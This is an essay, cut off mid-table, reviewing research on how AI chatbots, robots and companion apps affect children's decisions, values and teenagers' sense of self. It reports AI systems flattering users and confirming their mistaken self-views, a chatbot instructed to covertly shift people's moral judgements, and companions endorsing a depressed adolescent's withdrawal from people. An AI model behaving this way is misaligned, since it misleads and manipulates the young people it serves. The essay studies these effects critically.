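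The paper's title overstates the result by using the word "susceptibility", since the experiment never tested whether the children believed or acted on anything. A true sentence about the moon is true whether a person or an AI wrote it, and only 22% of the children thought SmartBot always gave correct information. Difficulty telling AI-made content from human-made content matters more when the source is a reason for doubt, as with a made-up photograph or a product review that no customer wrote, than in a conversation with ChatGPT, where a child normally knows she is talking to an AI.

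Children can also know what they are dealing with and still overlook a reason for caution. Girouard and Gelman explained location trackers to people aged 4 to 17 and to adults, and asked how acceptable it was to track something that belonged to someone else. Adults objected that this invaded privacy or could help a thief. Until about the age of 11, children thought almost entirely about finding lost things. They were just as untroubled by a stranger looking through someone's online photos, and often held the owner responsible. Chatbots differ from trackers, but a nine-year-old who decides to tell a chatbot her secrets may also be overlooking reasons not to.

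### Alexa's instructions and parents' objections

The study in which children put up with Alexa's timers, by Beneteau, Boone and colleagues, involved ten American families with an Amazon Echo Dot. In *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, Beneteau writes that some participants felt their children listened to Alexa more than to family members, but that nobody knows whether this would last once the novelty wore off. One child used the device's random number generator to help decide when to start an activity.

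A random number is no reason to start anything at ten past four, but a child who accepts it may be giving up less autonomy than it seems. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education, that depending on things doesn't damage a child's freedom the way depending on other people's wills does. People don't resent rain for spoiling a picnic as they would resent a brother. But Rousseau also advised the tutor to arrange the pupil's surroundings in secret, so that the boy would think he was free but want only what the tutor wanted him to. Similarly, a child who obeys a timer set by their mother is still obeying her, but is less inclined to argue.

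Kucirkova and Hiniker (2023), in *Parents' ontological beliefs regarding the use of conversational agents at home*, interviewed eleven parents in Norway who had children aged three to five. The parents saw artificial conversation designed for profit as a possible threat to users' autonomy, and worried that instant gratification could harm children's development. They also thought that talking to a machine was a poor imitation of intimate conversation between people.

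Their objection to the profit motive applies whether the AI follows the child's wishes or steers the child. A company that wants children to return has a reason to give them whatever they ask for, and may also have a reason to steer them towards a purchase. A child can't easily weigh either motive, because neither comes up in the conversation. Parents steer children too, but usually for the child's sake, and a teenager can at least confront them about it.

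The interviews identify an objection but don't measure how many parents share it. Kucirkova and Hiniker recruited partly through university mailing lists and set out to study resistance to the technology, so they were likely to find parents who resisted it. The parents were also discussing voice assistants from 2022 or earlier, which could do little with a request except carry it out or abandon it.

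### When AI helps a child decide

A child can ask a chatbot about things that her parents don't know, don't want to discuss or would be upset to hear. For a girl in a community like the one Feinberg discussed, a source that her parents don't control may give her options for her future that they would rather she didn't have. A chatbot can also help a boy who is too embarrassed to ask anyone what happens at a funeral. He needs some idea of what people do there before he can judge for himself how to behave, and a plain answer gives him something to reason with. Kruger's experiment offers some support for this, since girls who questioned a friend and got answers tended to reason better afterwards, though few pairs talked that way.

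AI can also ask children questions instead of answering theirs. In 2022, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a smart speaker or a person, with or without questions during the story. The questions helped children understand the story and talk about it more, with much the same effect whether the speaker or the person asked them. This is good evidence that a machine can prompt a small child to think something through. But the researchers had written the program for one story, and understanding why a character is sad is easier than making a personal decision, such as whether to give up the violin.

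Zhao discusses four ways designers have tried to strengthen children's ability to decide, including scaffolding and nudging. Scaffolding draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that children learn most from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. The designer builds on what a child already knows and leaves the decision to her. A nudge arranges a choice so that one option becomes more likely, for instance by making "take a break" the largest button on a game's screen. Zhao counts both as support for autonomy, but this seems too generous a description of nudges, because a nudge can work without the child noticing it. She then stops playing for a reason she has never considered, though the nudge may still be good for her.

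Zhao mainly criticises designers for focusing on the child acting alone and neglecting the people around her. An app could instead make it easy for a teenager to ask others for guidance, while leaving the choice to her. Zhao also warns against protecting children so thoroughly that they never practise making their own judgements. If Nora's parents respond to what happened with the violin by forbidding her to ask a chatbot about anything important, they will shield her from some bad advice, but she will not get better at recognising it.

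## Values and where children get them

Even if Nora, the ten-year-old who gave up the violin, had thought about her decision for a month, she would still have needed some idea of what mattered to her, such as music, finishing what she starts or having free afternoons. These values can be hard to tell apart from other reasons for acting. Suppose nine-year-old Leo finds a classmate's football card on the classroom floor. He would like to keep it, which is a preference. He thinks nobody saw him pick it up, which is a belief about a fact and may be wrong. If he returns the card only because the school punishes theft, he is obeying a rule out of fear. If he is sure he could get away with keeping it but returns it because keeping it would be wrong, he is acting on a value.

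An adult who sees Leo hand the card back can't tell which of these reasons led him to do it. So psychologists who study honesty often leave a child alone with something tempting and film the child with a hidden camera.

### How a child comes to care

Children pick up many values by imitation. *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents* (Bailey, Patel and Gurari, 2021) draws on the psychologist Barbara Rogoff, who describes children as apprentices who learn what people value by watching them and joining in. When a mother takes ten minutes to walk back to a shop and return extra change, her daughter sees that she thinks honesty is worth the effort. A chatbot can recommend honesty and give a child plenty of words to copy, but it never has to give anything up to be honest.

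A child who understands the reasons for a value can apply it to new situations. Chatbots are good at giving reasons, and can explain for the fifth time why it hurts to have someone read your diary. But her father can also remind her how furious she was when her sister read hers, and a chatbot may not know about that.

A child may understand why stealing is wrong but not care much until he sees a classmate searching under the desks for what he took. A chatbot can ask him to imagine this, but nobody in the conversation is upset. Being trusted seems to matter too. *Trusting young children to help causes them to cheat less* reports five studies with a total of 328 children, aged about six. Children cheated less if an adult had trusted them to help her with a task. A chatbot can also ask for help, but an older child may realise that it doesn't need any.

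Children also revise their values when somebody challenges them. A girl who believes that friends never tell on each other may have to rethink what loyalty covers, without giving it up, when her friend bullies a younger boy. A chatbot can raise such cases whenever she likes. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes scholars who want AI to prompt this kind of reflection rather than act as a moral authority. The boy's older sister would still be angry at school the next day, but if the chatbot drops the subject as soon as the girl gets annoyed, she has little reason to reconsider.

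### Passing on, confirming or weakening

AI could affect a child's values in three ways. A twelve-year-old might think it is fine to leave a new pupil out of his group. A chatbot could pass on a particular value, for instance by telling him that people owe nothing to anyone they haven't chosen as a friend. It could confirm whatever he already thinks, just as it would confirm whatever the new pupil thinks. Or it could weaken the process by which he revises his values, so that after a year of easy answers he seldom wonders whether he is wrong.

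Children who use AI should become more alike if it mostly passes on its own values. If it mostly confirms the values they already have, they should become surer of themselves and perhaps move further apart. If it makes them less likely to revise their values, the effect might appear only in how they respond when someone gives them a good reason to change their minds, and not in what they believe.

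The argument about push-back concerns whether AI confirms the values children already hold and makes them less likely to revise them. Most of the experiments with children instead test whether a machine can pass on a value or change how children behave.

### A doll that said hitting was OK

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested whether a talking doll could sway children's judgments about how to behave. The doll, My Friend Cayla, had the voice of a small girl, and a researcher controlled what it said from a phone. The 40 children, aged 4 to 10, first answered five questions alone on a tablet. Two were moral questions about whether it is OK to tease or hit another child, and three were about conventions, such as wearing a costume to daycare. Then 12 children played noughts and crosses with the doll and 14 played with an adult. When these children answered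 the questions again, their partner said each time that the act was OK, but didn't argue if the child disagreed. The other 14 children had no partner.

Williams and colleagues counted how often children switched from "not OK" to "OK". The table gives the median share of answers switched and whether it differed significantly from the group without a partner.

| Questions | With the doll | With the adult |
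|---|---|---|
| All five | 20% (significant) | 40% (significant) |
| Moral | 0% (significant) | 0% (not significant) |
| Conventions | 33% (not significant) | 67% (significant) |

The researchers conclude that the doll influenced children's moral judgements but not their judgements about conventions. Twelve children is a small sample for that conclusion. A median of zero means that at least half of them changed neither moral answer, so the result comes from a minority. The researchers also ran six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. They didn't directly test whether the doll's influence differed from the adult's.

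A second task tested conduct. A researcher gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to open it and left for five minutes. Some children had no partner. For the rest, the doll or the adult encouraged the child once a minute to look, ending with a direct suggestion to open the box. One boy moved the box away and told the doll, "No Cayla, you're being very naughty." Eight children opened the box, six of them with the adult. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than those with no partner.

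The doll got some children to press "OK" on a tablet but hardly any to break a rule. The researchers suggest that some who changed their answers were testing how the doll would react. Others treated it as a younger child who needed teaching. The boy with the box had to defend a rule to a doll that kept questioning it, which he wouldn't have practiced if the doll had agreed with him.

### Sharing and lying with robots

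Robots may have more influence when they set an example. Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021), in *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?*, had 61 children aged 8 to 10 take turns with a robot in a game against a computer. After each of four rounds, they could give away stickers. Children who saw the robot give generously gave away more than those who saw it give little. They also came to think that sharing is more common among children. Every child saw one robot or the other, so the difference in giving may be due as much to the stingy robot lowering it as to the generous one raising it.

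Children also share because somebody is watching. In *The effect of a social robot on the sharing behavior of young children* (Li, Liu and Pang, 2025), 162 Chinese children aged three and five decided how many stickers to give to a child they didn't know. The three-year-olds gave 1.6 on average when nobody was watching, 3.1 in front of a person and 3.6 in front of a robot. The five-year-olds gave 3.3 even when nobody was watching, and an observer made much less difference. In a second experiment, three-year-olds shared more in front of a robot that seemed able to think and decide than in front of one that didn't. A robot might therefore lead three-year-olds to share more without making them value generosity, and the effect might end once the robot is switched off.

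The evidence on lying is weaker. Serras Pereira, Nijs and colleagues (2016), in *Children's lying behaviour in interactions with personified robots*, told 85 Dutch children aged 4 to 6 not to look at a toy behind them, then left them alone. Fifty peeked. The share who lied about it was 77% with a person, 92% with a robot dog and 95% with a humanoid robot. That means about four of 17 children told the person the truth, and about two of 33 told a robot the truth. The researchers call this difference a tendency and report no significance test for it. Children may have thought that a robot wouldn't notice a lie, or that lying to one does no harm. Few of the lies were convincing, because nearly all the children who peeked revealed something about the toy, a rubber duck, that they could only have known by looking.

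### Advice from language models

None of these machines gave the kind of advice a chatbot can. *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, in Neuroscience News, describes a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 65.6% of those who use chatbots seek advice from them. But experiments in which children or teenagers take moral advice from a language model are hard to find.

In *An Experimental and Qualitative Comparison of the Quality of Dating Advice*, 404 teenagers aged 13 to 17 read about three dating conflicts and rated advice from parents and from language models. They rated the models' advice about 0.3 standard deviations higher for helping with coping, for trustworthiness and for how likely they were to follow it. Parents tended to dismiss the problems as temporary. ChatGPT and Gemini were often too accommodating and sometimes reinforced an extreme reading of events.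 The best-rated answers accepted the teenager's feelings, questioned her view of the situation and suggested what to do next.

Teenagers may therefore welcome some disagreement if it comes with sympathy. But they were rating advice to strangers about conflicts taken from an app. A girl who approves of such advice may feel differently when a chatbot questions her own account of a conflict. The ratings also don't show whether anyone's values changed.

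The only evidence on whether talking with a chatbot can change someone's moral values comes from studies that didn't involve children. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people judged moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with one that wasn't. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice the attempt and found both chatbots equally likeable. The ordinary chatbot didn't change their judgements. This suggests that a company could deliberately change users' moral judgements, but not that every conversation does so by accident.

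People also follow AI's advice readily. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they followed its advice, though it didn't improve their well-being. The chatbot's reasoning may not be why they followed it. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, found that participants accepted moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a person. If children respond in the same way, a chatbot's moral verdicts may influence them more than its explanations do.

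In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI's approval made adults surer that they were right, which is evidence that AI can reinforce views people already hold. Mainstream chatbots do better with more extreme views. *Children of the Digital Age* describes tests in which researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. Companion apps did worse than general assistants. Harmful replies usually supported a conspiracy theory rather than violence, and they became more likely as conversations went on. At ten replies per conversation, as many as a third of the mainstream conversations could have contained a high-risk reply, or far fewer if such replies came in clusters.

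No experiment seems to have tested whether AI weakens the way children revise their values, although this effect would matter most if the argument about push-back is right.

### Whose values a model expresses

Suppose a fifteen-year-old has to choose between a school trip and her cousin's wedding. In some families the wedding obviously comes first, while in others the choice is hers. A chatbot that tells her to do what feels right for her favors the second view, perhaps without anyone at the company having intended it.

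Researchers test which values models tend to favor by giving them questions from international surveys and comparing their answers with those of people in different countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five GPT models gave answers most like those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. It adds that training on human preferences builds in the cultural background of the people who rate the answers. If so, children in Lagos and Jakarta might both get advice that would seem most natural in Toronto.

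But children in different countries don't all hear the same thing. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the position models treat as neutral depends on the language of the question. No language leans consistently one way, and the positions in two languages can be far apart on one topic but close together or reversed on another. A girl who asks the same question in her parents' language and in her school's language might therefore get two different ideas of what is neutral.

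Companies could try to match each country's values instead. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines a trade-off between matching a culture and preserving the diversity within it. Moroccans disagree about marriage and religion, and a chatbot that gave every Moroccan teenager the most common Moroccan answer would hide that disagreement from them. Teenagers also often disagree with adults, who are the people the values surveys question.

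Children who get similar advice won't necessarily become more alike. *Cheating and the effect of promises in Indian and German children* (Kanngiesser, 2023) reports that promising not to cheat reduced cheating among Indian children aged 7 to 12 but not among German children, who cheated less to begin with. An AI that asked every child to promise not to cheat could therefore have different effects in the two countries.

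### Schools, books and television

Children have always got values from outside their families. Schools teach values on purpose, and films can convey them too. Bailey and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 of the highest-grossing children's films from 2004 to 2016, which found that more than two-thirds emphasised thin girls and muscular boys.

Stories can also change what children do. Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, told stories to five- and six-year-olds who had just peeked at a forbidden toy, then asked whether they had looked. Of the 36 who heard about a boy whose uncle praised him for owning up, 13 confessed. Three of 36 confessed after an unrelated story, and five of 36 after a story about a boy whose father punished him for lying. Earlier studies in other countries had mixed results, and this one measured only what children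 said a few minutes later. Still, the effect is at least as clear as any that Cayla had.

The fact that AI carries values is therefore no objection to it. *Navigating the ethical future of conversational AI use by youth* (Fogarty and Song, 2025) calls chatbots a "super peer", a term earlier researchers used for the media, because both can offer young people information and encouragement beyond what parents and friends provide. Unlike a film, a chatbot can reply to a boy who thinks the hero was wrong, which may help him think or may talk him out of a good point. Children of the Digital Age also describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested whether conversations of about seven minutes could persuade people to sign real petitions or give to charity. The published paper concludes that AI can persuade people to take political action.

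Personalised answers also leave children with less to discuss together. When a class has watched the same film, one pupil can say it was unfair to the villain and the others can disagree. If thirty pupils each ask a chatbot what loyalty requires, each has a different conversation that nobody else has heard. A father reading a story aloud can stop to say he thinks the hero behaved badly, but he can't comment on a conversation he doesn't know about.

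Talks between best friends are just as private and personal, and parents have never been able to hear most of them. But a friend's bad advice reaches only a few people, and the friend may have to live with the results. When a company updates a popular chatbot, it can change the advice given to millions of children at once, and their parents may have no way to notice.

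## The sense of self in adolescence

An adolescent's self-concept is what they believe about who they are, such as "I'm funny", "I'm bad at maths" or "I don't let people down". These beliefs can be false, and they are distinct from values. A girl can value loyalty and still be wrong about whether she is a loyal friend. Self-esteem is how good a person feels about themselves overall. A boy can know how badly he plays football and not mind, so an accurate self-concept and high self-esteem don't depend on each other. Identity, as psychologists use the word for adolescence, also includes commitments that a person expects to carry into adult life, such as to a kind of work, a faith or a political outlook.

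A chatbot that always approves could raise a teenager's self-esteem while making her self-concept less accurate. Some researchers also measure self-concept clarity, which is how definite and stable a person's beliefs about herself are, whether or not they are accurate.

### Exploring and committing

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson argued in the 1950s and 1960s that forming an identity is the main task of adolescence. Teenagers have to work out which of their childhood roles and beliefs to keep, and Erikson thought those who failed would be confused about their place in the world. Many societies allow them a "moratorium", a period in which they can try things without anyone holding them to the result. Erikson also thought that teenagers in love spend so much time talking because each is trying to get a clearer sense of who they are from the other's responses.

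The psychologist James Marcia made this measurable. In 1966, he interviewed 86 male college students about work, religion and politics, and asked whether they had seriously considered alternatives and whether they had settled on anything. The two answers combine to give four possible positions.

| | Has explored alternatives | Has not explored |
|---|---|---|
| Has made a commitment | Achievement | Foreclosure |
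| Has made no commitment | Moratorium | Diffusion |

A girl who plans to be a dentist because her mother is one, and has never considered anything else, is in foreclosure. Marcia found that students in foreclosure lost self-esteem more easily when they received unfavourable information about themselves. Later studies found that many people don't move neatly towards achievement, and that adults often reopen questions they had settled. Marcia's scheme fits best where young people are free to choose their work and beliefs.

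A companion app may be a good place for a teenager to explore, because she can try out a role and drop it the same evening. It is less clear how the app could help her commit to a role, since she would need to find out whether she can keep it up when other people are relying on her. The app might even encourage foreclosure. If a shy thirteen-year-old says he isn't a people person and the chatbot praises his self-knowledge, he may stop exploring whether that is true.

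### Three quarrels with Jess

People learn some things about themselves from how others react. A boy knows what he meant by a joke, but he has to see who laughs to find out how it sounded. Mead thought the self is built from other people's attitudes, but the point here requires only that other people notice things about us that we miss.

Other people's reactions are imperfect evidence of what they think. In a 1979 research review, the psychologists Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman found that people's views of themselves were much closer to how they thought others saw them than to how others actually saw them. Friends are often too polite to say what they think, so people guess. A chatbot's assessment is explicit, which a teenager may find easier to accept than a friend's silence.

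A reaction is informative only if it would probably have been different if the facts were different. Suppose fifteen-year-old Hannah falls out with her friend Jess three times in one term. The first time, Hannah had pulled out of Jess's birthday an hour before it started. The second time, she had repeated something Jess told her in confidence. The third time, Jess was being unreasonable. After each quarrel, Hannah tells a chatbot that Jess has become unfriendly, and it answers that Jess is at fault and Hannah deserves better friends.

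Hannah might be a considerate friend, or she might be someone who often lets friends down. Say she starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Her sister, who knows both girls, would take her side in 80% of quarrels if she were considerate and in 30% if she weren't. The chatbot would take her side in 95% and 90%. For each reaction she hears, Hannah should update her odds like this:

odds of being considerate afterwards = odds before × (chance of the reaction if considerate / chance of the reaction if not)

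| What Hannah hears about the three quarrels | Calculation | Chance that she is considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Her sister takes her side once | 0.8/0.3 × (0.2/0.7)² | 18% |
| The chatbot takes her side three times, and she allows for its habit of agreeing | (0.95/0.90)³ | 54% |
| The chatbot takes her side three times, and she trusts it as she would her sister | (0.8/0.3)³ | 95% |

Hannah learns almost nothing from the chatbot's support, and her mistake is to treat it as if it came from her sister. The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the three reactions as independent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses mathematics to make the general point that if an AI picks its examples to fit what the user already believes, even a perfectly rational user who doesn't know this will become very sure of a belief on little evidence.

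By the end of term, Hannah believes she is an easy-going person whose friends keep letting her down. Her self-esteem is fine, and her self-concept is clear and stable, so measuring either would not reveal a problem. When another friend goes quiet, she already has an explanation. As Cheng and colleagues point out, people like to think of themselves as generous and honourable, and a sycophantic reply supports that belief without prompting them to reflect on it.

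The example works only if Hannah has fairly little other evidence about herself. But Jess may stop inviting her, and her sister may volunteer an opinion. To keep her view of herself, Hannah would have to explain all of this away, and the chatbot may help her do that.

### Leuenberger's argument

The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger develops this worry in *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, and in a summary post, *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*. Leuenberger starts from the claim that other people shape our self-image. Someone whose jokes get laughs may come to think she is funny, and someone whom others call stubborn may come to believe it. People use these beliefs to plan their lives and deal with others, so it matters where the beliefs come from. AI companions also react to people and give them advice, but they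 are highly agreeable, adapt to each user's preferences and require no commitment.

Leuenberger thinks this can distort a self-image in two main ways. Companions tend not to respond to cruelty with the anger or self-defence it would normally provoke, so users may conclude that their behaviour is tolerable. Companions also have only the user's account of what happened, so they are badly placed to correct users who are deceiving themselves. Hannah's chatbot had no information about the birthday because she didn't mention it. A franker chatbot could have asked what happened before Jess went cold, but it would still have relied on Hannah's answer.

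Relationships are also part of who people are, according to Leuenberger. Supporting a friend through a bad year can become part of how a person understands herself, but an AI companion has no hardships for her to help it through. The company that runs the companion can also change it or shut it down at any time. Many users of the companion app Replika were upset when an update altered their companion's personality. People who are ashamed of the relationship may also have to hide a part of themselves that matters to them.

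But Leuenberger also sees opportunities in the same features. A conversation that is entirely about the user can prompt reflection, as a diary does, and may show her that she has been contradicting herself. She can describe something embarrassing, or go over the same trouble repeatedly, without tiring anyone. She can also try out being bolder or being a different person altogether.

The argument is about users in general, and Leuenberger expects the effects to vary from person to person. The argument seems to apply more strongly to teenagers, whose view of themselves is less settled, though they also get a lot of blunt feedback at school. It's hard to tell when approval helps. If a girl wrongly thinks she is boring, an agreeable AI companion might correct her self-image by laughing at her jokes, but it might also agree that she is boring if she keeps saying so.

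### What teenagers say about companions

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and four co-authors, two of them high school students, also worry in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that teenagers who get constant validation from AI will come to expect it from friends and romantic partners. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* calls this a study in its headline but describes an argument informed by conversations with teenagers, and gives no sample size or measured outcome. Ha is also recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for a study that will follow them for 18 months, partly through data from their phones, and should provide much better evidence.

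Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, cite a survey in which about three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, about a third of them for social purposes. The survey counted ChatGPT as a companion if a teenager used it to talk about their day. ASU News reports a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which 42% of students said they or someone they knew had used AI for friendship-related purposes, and 19% said the same of romantic relationships. The share of students who had done these things themselves is probably lower.

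Teenagers' own accounts reveal more about the self. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI. They searched for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", used a language model to find posts whose writers seemed to be 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand.

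| Reason for using Character.AI | Posts |
|---|---|
| Coping with stress or difficulties | 39 |
| Loneliness or isolation | 24 |
| Support with mental health | 13 |
| Creative outlet | 10 |
| Entertainment | 8 |

Emotional reasons clearly outnumber the others, but more than two-thirds of the posts gave no emotional reason, even assuming that no post gave two. The search terms also favored teenagers who were worried about their chatbot use, so a boy who writes stories with a chatbot and isn't worried about it would be unlikely to appear.

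Some posts directly concern the sense of self. One teenager valued the app because "I can be who I want". A 14-year-old wrote that it had "distorted my image about myself", without explaining how. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers, so the quotations may not be exact. Other teenagers had given up drawing or writing, and one remembered being a confident student who got top grades. In Marcia's terms, these teenagers had lost commitments they had already made, apparently because the app took up their time, which could happen whether or not it agreed with them too much.

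In 18 posts, teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had more of a social life. One stopped role-playing with a bot after finding a boyfriend. For these teenagers, the companion may have served as a moratorium in Erikson's sense, which they left when they found something better. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after Namvarpour and colleagues had collected the posts, so teenagers can no longer use the app in the same way.

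### Which came first

Teenagers who are already lonely or uncertain may be the ones who seek out AI companions, a caveat that also applies to the Jed Foundation's figures on distress. Kim and colleagues found signs of this pattern. They showed two short conversations to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each. In both conversations, a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas. One chatbot was warm and said it cared, while the other was kind but reminded her that AI has no feelings. Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the warm chatbot, compared with 53% of parents.

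The adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot were doing worse than those who preferred the plainer one. On the scales below, ten points is one standard deviation in the reference population, and a higher score means more of what the scale measures.

| | Preferred the warm chatbot | Preferred the plainer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
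| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Reading two transcripts can't have harmed the teenagers' family relationships, so troubled teenagers probably find warmth more appealing. Many of them had used companion apps before, which could have affected both their relationships and their taste in chatbots, but the pattern for family relationships and anxiety remained when the researchers accounted for this.

Studies that follow people over time can test whether earlier distress predicts later AI use or the other way round, but few have done this with teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, describes one such study of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, largely because distressed teenagers wanted escape and company, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health.

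Among adults, loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and those who used chatbots more later felt more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the researchers found only that less connected people later used chatbots more. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who used chatbots more for socializing tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. But the links were weak, and the researchers measured all three at the second survey, so they can't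 show which came first.

Experiments have so far found that chatbots have little effect on loneliness in either direction. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) appears to summarise the same trial, and reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships and was less habit-forming than word games.

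But loneliness is different from self-concept, and Hannah might not be lonely. Studies that measure something closer to self-concept have other limits. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* surveyed students three times and linked dependence on AI with lower self-esteem and later distress. If AI mainly flattered students, one would expect nearly the opposite. The study was observational, so it may be that low self-esteem led students to rely on AI more. In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity*, Guan (2026) ran a randomised experiment that measured self-concept clarity, but the participants used AI to make pictures of themselves rather than talking to it.

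### Rehearsal, privacy and support

A boy who thinks he may be gay might want to say so once to an AI, which can't tell his classmates, before he tells his brother. He can find out how it feels to say it and change the wording. If he later decides he isn't gay, nobody at school will remind him of what he said. This is the kind of exploration Erikson and Marcia described, and for some teenagers it has serious consequences anywhere else.

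Ha and colleagues accept that AI can help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ, or who can't easily get counselling. Some teenagers in the Drexel study had created a bot as a father figure because their own parents were absent or unkind. One had dropped out of school at 15, seen many therapists and found no reason to keep going until discovering Character.AI. Criticism of the app for not pushing back enough should take into account how much it helped this teenager.

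Such cases also complicate the idea that other people's reactions are good evidence about oneself, because prejudiced people would react in much the same way whatever the teenager was like. If everyone around a gay boy tells him that there is something wrong with him, a chatbot that tells him there isn't may be the only one giving him an accurate view. Unlike Hannah, whose account of the quarrels is wrong, he doesn't need the chatbot to disagree with him. But accuracy matters in both cases, and a chatbot that agreed with everything would be right about the boy only by luck. If he came to share his neighbours' opinion of him, it might agree with that too.

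Isolated teenagers also have the fewest people to correct an AI companion's mistakes. Nagata and colleagues describe a test in which 90% of companions and supportive chatbots endorsed a depressed adolescent's plan to withdraw from people and talk only to AI. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt supported by AI at one point were less lonely at the next, but that this support also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people. Practising a hard conversation privately with AI should make the real one easier, but it may also lead teenagers to postpone it.

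### Whether agreement is the cause

None of the studies of teenagers described here isolates agreement as the cause of a change in how they see themselves. Kim and colleagues came fairly close in method, since every adolescent read both conversations, but they set out to vary warmth rather than agreement. Both chatbots accepted the pupil's account and encouraged her to speak to her group. The plainer one added that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally, while the warm one promised to support her whatever happened. The two therefore also differed slightly in what they said about the classmates, and it is impossible to tell from the adolescents' preference which difference mattered.

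Some experiments with other participants do concern agreement. Cheng and colleagues varied how much an AI agreed with adults and found that agreement made them surer they were in the right, but believing you were right in one quarrel is different from believing you are a considerate person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that repeated conversations about personal dilemmas changed how participants approached their close relationships. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek advice from the sycophantic AI as from friends and family. This is closer to Hannah's term of quarrels, though it concerns where people turn for advice, not what they believe about their own character.

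In a June 2026 poll by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), more than a third of people who use AI companions said that theirs agrees with them too much. Noticing this should help them discount the praise, as Hannah failed to do, but they still wouldn't know what an honest friend would have said.

Researchers could ask a teenager to rate how reliable, generous and fair she is, and ask several classmates to rate her on the same scales. Asking only how she feels about herself wouldn't be enough, since Hannah would report that she felt fine. The classmates would sometimes be wrong or unkind, but researchers could add these ratings to a trial like the one that could test carryover. If the gap between teenagers' own ratings and their classmates' ratings widened only among those with the more agreeable chatbot, the chatbot's agreement would be the likely reason.

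## Designing AI that disagrees with children

To run a trial like that, developers would have to build a chatbot that disagrees with teenagers, and decide how it should disagree. In 2012, Kahn and colleagues described two ways of designing a humanlike robot and saw a problem with each.

One option is to build a robot that lets people treat it as an object. Designers would have to assume that mistreating robots doesn't lead children to mistreat people, and that robots won't replace people so much that children stop learning to give and take. The other option is to have the robot claim human qualities, as Robovie did when it said it was scared of the closet. Kahn and colleagues doubt that robots can ever have such qualities, so a child who believed these claims would probably be wrong. They suggest only that people keep speaking up for what is deepest in human life, such as love, creativity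 and moral responsibility, and judge robots and their makers by that standard. This doesn't tell designers how a robot should respond when a boy shouts at it.

Both designs concern what a robot claims for itself. But a machine can also object on behalf of another child who isn't present. Nobody doubts that child's moral standing, so the machine doesn't have to claim any of its own. This leaves open how children should treat the machine, but the argument about push-back mostly concerns how they learn to treat people.

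### Six replies to one order

Suppose nine-year-old Sam tells an AI to write a message throwing his friend Omar off their football team because Omar missed a penalty.

| Design | What the AI does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Requires polite speech | Waits for "please", then writes the message | Sam learns manners but still gets his way |
| Protests in its own name | Says that writing something so unkind would upset it | Sam believes a false claim, or learns to ignore protests |
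| Gives reasons | Says that one missed penalty is a poor reason to drop a player | Sam adopts its opinion without thinking |
| Asks for the absent friend's side | Asks how Omar would describe the match | In other cases, a bullied child may start making excuses for the bully |
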